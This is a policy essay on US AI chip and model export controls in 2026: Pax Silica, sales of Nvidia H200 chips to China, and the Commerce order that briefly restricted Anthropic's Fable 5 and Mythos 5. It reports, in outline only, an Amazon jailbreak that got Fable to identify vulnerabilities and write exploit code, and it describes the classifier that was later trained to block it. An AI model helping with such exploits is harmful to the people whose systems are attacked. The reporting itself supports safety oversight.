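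American officials and lawmakers disagree about how carefully BIS examined the applications. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, together 31 percent of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some of them only after BIS had approved their licenses. Nvidia's applications also named two firms that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, suspects are fronts for smuggling. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals.

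Nvidia answers that the review took more than half a year and came with strict conditions. Inquisitr reports that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought an approval rate of one in four showed that BIS was not approving everything. He is right about that, but the rate alone doesn't show much restraint, since a company can request far more chips than it expects to get.

Selling controlled goods to China doesn't necessarily break up a suppliers' group. Members of the existing groups make their own licensing decisions, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group made a much larger exception in 2008, when it exempted India from one of its central conditions at Washington's request. But every member had to agree to that exemption, while no partner had a vote on selling the H200 to China.

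The $600 million payment, a quarter of $2.4 billion, makes it harder for Washington to ask other governments to restrict exports. When the Dutch government stops ASML from shipping a machine to China, ASML loses the sale, and Dutch officials can now point out that the US government takes a share of Nvidia's sales there.

Elcano sees a "moving gap" strategy behind the policy, in which the United States sells China chips that a newer generation has already overtaken, uses the revenue to pay for the next one, and tries to stay six to 18 months ahead. Elcano also considers the H200 decision a concession to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A coalition could in principle adopt the moving gap as its common rule and sell China nothing newer than the previous generation. The rule would work better for chips than for chipmaking machines, because an older machine can keep producing chips for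 many years. The partners would also need a say in setting that limit, which Washington currently sets alone.

### Beijing's response

On 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI belongs to all of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive "small circles". Her remarks appear in 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an AI-generated news item on a Chinese financial site. Nine days later, Science and Technology Daily used very similar language and also argued that the members' own companies would lose markets if China were excluded. That argument is less persuasive because Beijing is keeping hundreds of thousands of H200s out of its own market.

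China has also been building its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency released a plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

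The Chinese organization isn't a suppliers' bloc either. Beijing presents it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, and its members do not appear to have agreed to refuse anyone technology. That makes it easy for a country like Kazakhstan to join both groups. If Pax Silica began requiring members to restrict sales to China, joining both would become much harder, and some members might leave.

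China's control of minerals gives it a more direct way to respond. It mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90 percent, according to Elcano, and in 2023 it put export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Beijing can refuse a sale without consulting partners. It could punish Japan for joining joint export controls while still supplying South Korea, which would test the group's unity more severely than anything so far. Elcano expects some dependence on Chinese supplies to last at least a decade, even if other countries build alternatives. Members therefore have a reason to secure minerals before they take up joint export controls.

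### A political signal, or a base for something firmer

Elcano sees Pax Silica mainly as a political message that gives a grand name to policies already under way, without creating or removing any policy instruments. Elcano wrote before the group tripled in size and before the San Francisco Declaration, but little has happened since to prove it wrong. The new definitions have no legal effect, the working groups are still only a proposal, and the largest changes in American chip policy have come from BIS.

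Bean, a technology policy fellow at the think tank ORF America, is more hopeful. Writing after the June summit, he acknowledged the criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States. He still considers it the "best-placed plurilateral initiative" for keeping American technological leadership, an aim both US parties share. No country can supply everything AI needs, and he thinks a loose structure of one declaration and many bilateral agreements lets Washington draw on each partner's strengths.

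Bean concedes that there are few tangible results so far. He points to a training program with Stanford University and the pilot scheme for cargo in Panama, which he thinks could help enforce controls on minerals and AI chips by tracking shipments. He wanted investments, mineral purchase agreements or money from Congress by the first anniversary in December 2026. Another of his essays is titled *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*.

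The two readings are compatible, since Elcano describes the arrangements governments had already made, while Bean describes what they could build. But Bean mostly asks for projects. Mines, factories and an active investment fund would strengthen Pax Silica, and its members could still disagree completely about what to sell to China.

Another argument for building on Pax Silica is that the obvious alternative, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works badly. Changing its control list requires every member's consent, and Russia is a member. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have found it hard to add new technologies to the list, and several have adopted similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking outside the arrangement. A group without Russia could move faster, but it would still need to limit decisions to governments that have something to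 withhold.

### Steps toward a bloc

A bloc would probably have to start with a few members. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could form a committee within Pax Silica, and Taiwan could adopt the same rules through a parallel statement, as it did with the first declaration. They would then need to take several steps:

1. Agree on a short list with technical thresholds, covering AI chips, high-bandwidth memory, and chipmaking machines with their parts and servicing.
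2. Write that list into national law, so that each government can refuse the same goods.
3. Tell one another in confidence about refused sales.
4. Consult before approving a sale that another member has refused.
5. Give members easier access to one another's technology in return.

BIS has already rewarded countries for matching US export controls, though on a small scale. In September 2024 it created a license exception that let countries with equivalent controls on certain quantum and chipmaking technologies get those goods without a license. Pax Silica's promise to "endeavor" to provide access is much vaguer.

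Consultation would be the hardest step for Washington, because the rule would have to apply to American companies too. If Japan refused to sell equipment to a Chinese factory, an American company could not fill the order until the two governments had talked. The United States accepts this for nuclear dual-use goods but has shown little interest in doing so for chips.

So far, Pax Silica's proposed working groups show few signs of such a plan. The State Department's description of them, as reported in Times of Oman, does not mention a control list or notices of refusal. The case for calling Pax Silica an early suppliers' bloc would be stronger if the Dutch government joined the working group on security and resilience.

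Some members of Congress would rather pressure allies. A bill known as the MATCH Act would give allied governments a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If a government missed the deadline, American rules would extend to its companies' sales. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. It could produce the same restrictions in several countries, which is one feature of a bloc, and could do so faster than a working group. But it would give the allies no part in later decisions. The Dutch government could tighten its rules on ASML to meet the deadline, and Washington could then license another generation of Nvidia chips for China without consulting the Dutch.

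## Whether these arrangements carry any safety conditions

Most of the terms Washington has set for buyers of US AI technology are security conditions, which protect chips, model weights and data centers from theft, diversion or use by an adversary. Under the remote access rule, for example, a data center in Thailand can't get chips to serve large Chinese customers without a license. Safety conditions, by contrast, limit the harm that an AI system itself can do. A government could, for instance, require an independent laboratory to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons before the developer installs it abroad.

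Good security often helps safety, since someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But a secure data center with tracked chips can still run a dangerous model, and testing a model thoroughly doesn't prevent a spy from stealing it.

| Arrangement | Security terms | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Facility standards, chip counts, limits on exporting weights | No required tests, though BIS hoped the limits on weights would leave time for safeguards |
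| American AI Exports Program | No suppliers from countries of concern, a cybersecurity plan | None |
| Gulf chip approvals | Reporting, customer screening | None known |
| Chip sales to China since January 2026 | Customer screening, laboratory checks on chips | None |
| Remote access rule | Licenses for serving Chinese companies and for five more countries | None |
| Pax Silica declarations | Cooperation on enforcement, protection of sensitive technology | None known |
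| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | General support for "secure and trusted" AI | None |
| Technology prosperity deals | Enforcement of existing protections (Japan and South Korea) | Cooperation between testing institutes, with no duty to test |
| June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | A license for any foreign access | Commitments Anthropic made before Commerce lifted the order |

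The laboratory checks on chips for China measure how powerful a chip is, to prevent shipment of any chip stronger than BIS approved. They do not cover the models the buyer will run. The Gulf licenses are unpublished and could contain a safety term, but officials have described their conditions only as security and reporting requirements. G42's agreement with Microsoft covers responsible AI, but it is a contract between two companies.

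### The June 2026 statement on AI opportunity

At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 35 countries and regions signed a separate text on AI policy, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, according to Japan's foreign ministry. Its signers support "pro-innovation regulation" and want a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems".

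That is the statement's only reference to testing, and it describes testing as something companies should be free to do, not a requirement before release. The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear, and "trusted" appears six times without a definition. The signers also plan to look for ways to "jointly export our AI stack" but attach no conditions to those exports.

The signers of the statement "aim" and "endeavor", which is a little softer than MLex's summary of it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government with strict AI laws could sign without changing any of them. The statement therefore doesn't stop anyone from requiring safety tests, but it doesn't help them do so.

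Jacob Helberg of the State Department said at the signing that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National. He briefly mentioned dangers, which he described as threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity. That description covers a hacker who uses a model to attack a power company, but it less clearly covers a model that acts against its operator's wishes.

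The administration had already rejected global governance of AI at the India summit in February, according to the White House. However, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a senior State Department official saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues.

Some partners want much stricter safety conditions. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch government and the Commission had both signed the Pax Silica Declaration three months earlier, so at least two of the group's members support mandatory testing, but the group's texts do not require it.

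The US government has considered a different condition. In August, The Next Web reported on a draft American letter warning the 35 signers that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. That condition would not require a government to do any testing.

### Testing institutes in the technology prosperity deals

The technology prosperity deals address safety more directly. The British one covers cooperation between the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. The two bodies are to develop better ways of measuring AI models, better understand what the most advanced ones can do, and exchange staff. The deals with Japan and South Korea have similar clauses for those countries' AI safety institutes.

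The clauses don't give any institute a right to access a model or delay its release, and no chip sale depends on the institutes' findings. Common testing methods would matter if governments ever made exports depend on test results, because an American official would need to know what passing a Japanese test meant.

The Trump administration suspended work on the British deal in December 2025, but the British institute continued testing models. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the institute, the US government and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June 2026. This work seems to depend less on the deal than on developers' willingness to hand over their models, so a developer could stop it more easily than a trade dispute could.

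### The export order on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defending software.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic now needed a license to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) puts the time Anthropic had to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including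 Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers of a "jailbreak", a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should block. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says much weaker models could do the same. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code.

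Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the abilities in the Amazon report as far short of cutting-edge.

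Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Theற second power comes from a regulation that lets BIS privately inform a company that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia and a few other countries.

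That regulation is a poor fit for an order that reached a programmer in Toronto. Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the American side releases the technology itself. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code.

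The government could reply that a model's answers reveal something about the technology, because a rival can collect huge numbers of them and train a copy on them, a practice called distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make giving access to a model a release either.

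No court seems to have settled the question. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, which represented the company. The November remote access rule did not address the question.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed named partners to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place". He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and foreign users got Fable back the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when it restored the model to a set of American organizations.

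Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for these and future models
- to report malicious activity

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI tested the safeguards. The classifier flags more harmless coding requests than before.

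Neither model now requires a license, but Commerce reserved the right to restore the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Spencer Fane quotes the letter.

### Was the order a safety measure?

Lutnick justified the order on security grounds, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get the models. He again referred to "diversion risks" when he withdrew the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

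The order's scope also makes more sense as a security measure than as a safety measure. It applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak as a foreign spy. Americans lost access to the models because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted the kind of help Amazon described could have got it from a Chinese model that an American order couldn't shut off.

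Officials were nevertheless reacting to a safety problem, the failure of a safeguard. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The settlement addressed the failure with a better classifier, government testing and reports of misuse. Anthropic's foreign sales now depend partly on keeping those promises, which makes the settlement the only known case of an American AI export resting on something like a safety condition.

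The settlement is a weak model for a general rule because it covers only one company. Spencer Fane also points out that its specific terms are secret and that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to a hearing or an appeal. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable before its release, but that was not enough to protect the company.

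Some observers suspected a different motive, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. This dispute may have affected how officials handled the case. But officials also seem to have been concerned about powerful new models more broadly, since on the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Anthropic, by contrast, had received an order under threat of criminal penalties.

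Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A written safety condition would have answered most of these questions in advance.

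### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Two voluntary agreements from autumn 2026 deal with safety more directly. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Reuters and The Next Web have reported their main terms.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Six, including France and Canada |
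| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to its first deadlines | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Main promises | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Deadlines | Teams and auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | None |
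| Known link to exports | None | None |

The Paris Call's signers want advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when outside testing is needed. The Accord sets firmer dates, but its audits can only be as strict as the standards they apply, which are not due until a month after the companies hire their auditors.

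The US government did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. So the government that controls most exports of advanced chips has made no promise to other countries about testing, though several leading American companies have.

The export program's April rules don't require companies to join either agreement, and a foreign government can buy the same chips whether or not it signed in Paris. Under the Accord, Nvidia has agreed to a safety team and an auditor for itself, but it has no known duty to ask what its customers do.

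### How a safety condition on chips could work

Nuclear suppliers already make some sales depend on the buyer's conduct. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have agreed to sell reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons only if those countries open all their nuclear material to international inspectors. The group waived this condition for India in 2008.

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar bargain for AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI for safety, share AI's benefits with other countries, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international body certify countries that enforce agreed safety standards. Countries without a certificate could lose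 access to chips.

Both proposals apply the condition to a whole country, which would take years of negotiation. BIS could start sooner with a condition in a single company's license. It might read something like this, with the threshold borrowed from the Diffusion Rule and the 30 days from the voluntary testing period in an executive order of 2 June 2026:

1. The operator must report any plan to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations on the licensed chips.
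2. Before anyone releases that model, CAISI or a partner institute gets 30 days to test it and its safeguards.
3. The developer must fix serious failures before release and report serious incidents afterward.
4. If the operator or developer breaks these terms, BIS stops further shipments.

"Serious" would need a definition, as the Fable case shows. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft one for jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same thing. Under a rule based on these scores, Fable would probably have stayed online.

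The 35,000 GB300s that BIS approved for G42 could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days at full theoretical speed, or 33 days at a more realistic 40 percent. Twice-yearly reports, which the Diffusion Rule required for chip counts, would therefore be far too slow to check runs of this size. Inspectors would need notice before a run and a way to find unreported runs.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes one way to check how a developer trained a model. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and the developer keeps records of the training. An inspector picks some chips, compares their snapshots with the developer's records, and checks that the recorded training would have produced those weights. Someone also has to track chip sales so that the developer can't use a hidden stock of chips.

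The inspector doesn't need to examine many chips. If a share *f* of the chips took part in a secret run and the inspector picks *n* at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

G42 would need at least 7 percent of its 35,000 chips, even if they ran at full speed, to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations within six months. An inspector who checked 40 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one used in the run. This assumes that the operator can't fake a snapshot and that every chip is on the inspector's list.

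Stopping shipments to enforce a safety condition would hurt a buyer that wants each new generation of chips, but it wouldn't switch off the ones already delivered. Chips could also carry licenses that expire unless the seller renews them. That would be a much stronger penalty, but it would be much harder to persuade buyers to accept it. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers have already called Washington's power over Anthropic's models a "kill switch".

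BIS could try a condition like this when G42's approved status comes up for renewal in April 2027. The Commerce Department could also add safety terms to the on-demand export packages, or require the developer of any model in a designated package to have hired an outside auditor under the Accord.

For models offered over the internet, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of the control list. Developers would then at least know in advance which models the government was concerned about. BIS would still have to show that it has authority over remote access, the weak point in the June order.

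### Objections and replies

A government might prefer a Chinese supplier that sets no safety conditions. This risk is currently low for large projects because Huawei has so few chips to export. It is higher for small orders, but the condition above would hardly affect those, because a ministry with 2,000 H100s would need about 19 months at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The objection is harder to answer for models. A buyer can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on American chips without training anything, so a condition triggered by a large training run would never apply. BIS could also set rules for running models, but inspectors would have to monitor everyday use at thousands of sites. A chip condition is therefore best suited to new models trained on very large clusters and does little about models already in circulation.

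**The United States does not bind its own developers to safety conditions.** The June executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, as Spencer Fane quotes it. It would be awkward for Washington to require tests abroad that American developers can refuse. Buyers might reasonably suspect that it wanted to slow their developers down and protect its own.

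Nuclear sales show that an unequal arrangement can last. Countries with nuclear weapons are exempt from the inspections they require of others, and most buyers have accepted this, though many resent it. Applying the same terms to American companies would be fairer. They run much of the Gulf's new computing power, so a license condition on Stargate UAE would bind OpenAI and Oracle first. Anthropic wants rules for the whole industry. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

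An administration could misuse a vague safety condition to punish a company or pressure a foreign government during a trade dispute. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the Anthropic episode showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. He also pointed out that the agency that stopped Fable lets Nvidia sell powerful chips to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

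But leaving safety out of the rules hasn't prevented this kind of decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, by the former government lawyer Brian Egan, argues that without broader safety regulations, Commerce may be able to use only private, one-off orders. Published thresholds, a notice period and a right of appeal would leave officials less discretion than they had in June.

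The checking methods, including the snapshots, aren't ready. There is no public sign that anyone has used snapshots across a large commercial cluster, and a determined government might find ways to fake them. Buyers would also worry about letting inspectors near confidential models and data.

A first condition wouldn't need snapshots. CAISI and the British institute already test models before release, and an operator can report a planned training run without any new hardware. Very large training runs are hard to hide from the company that operates the data center. BIS could require tests and reports from American operators now and postpone inspecting foreign-run clusters until the technology works. This approach would miss a dishonest operator, but it would give the institutes a legal right to see models they now see only when a developer agrees.
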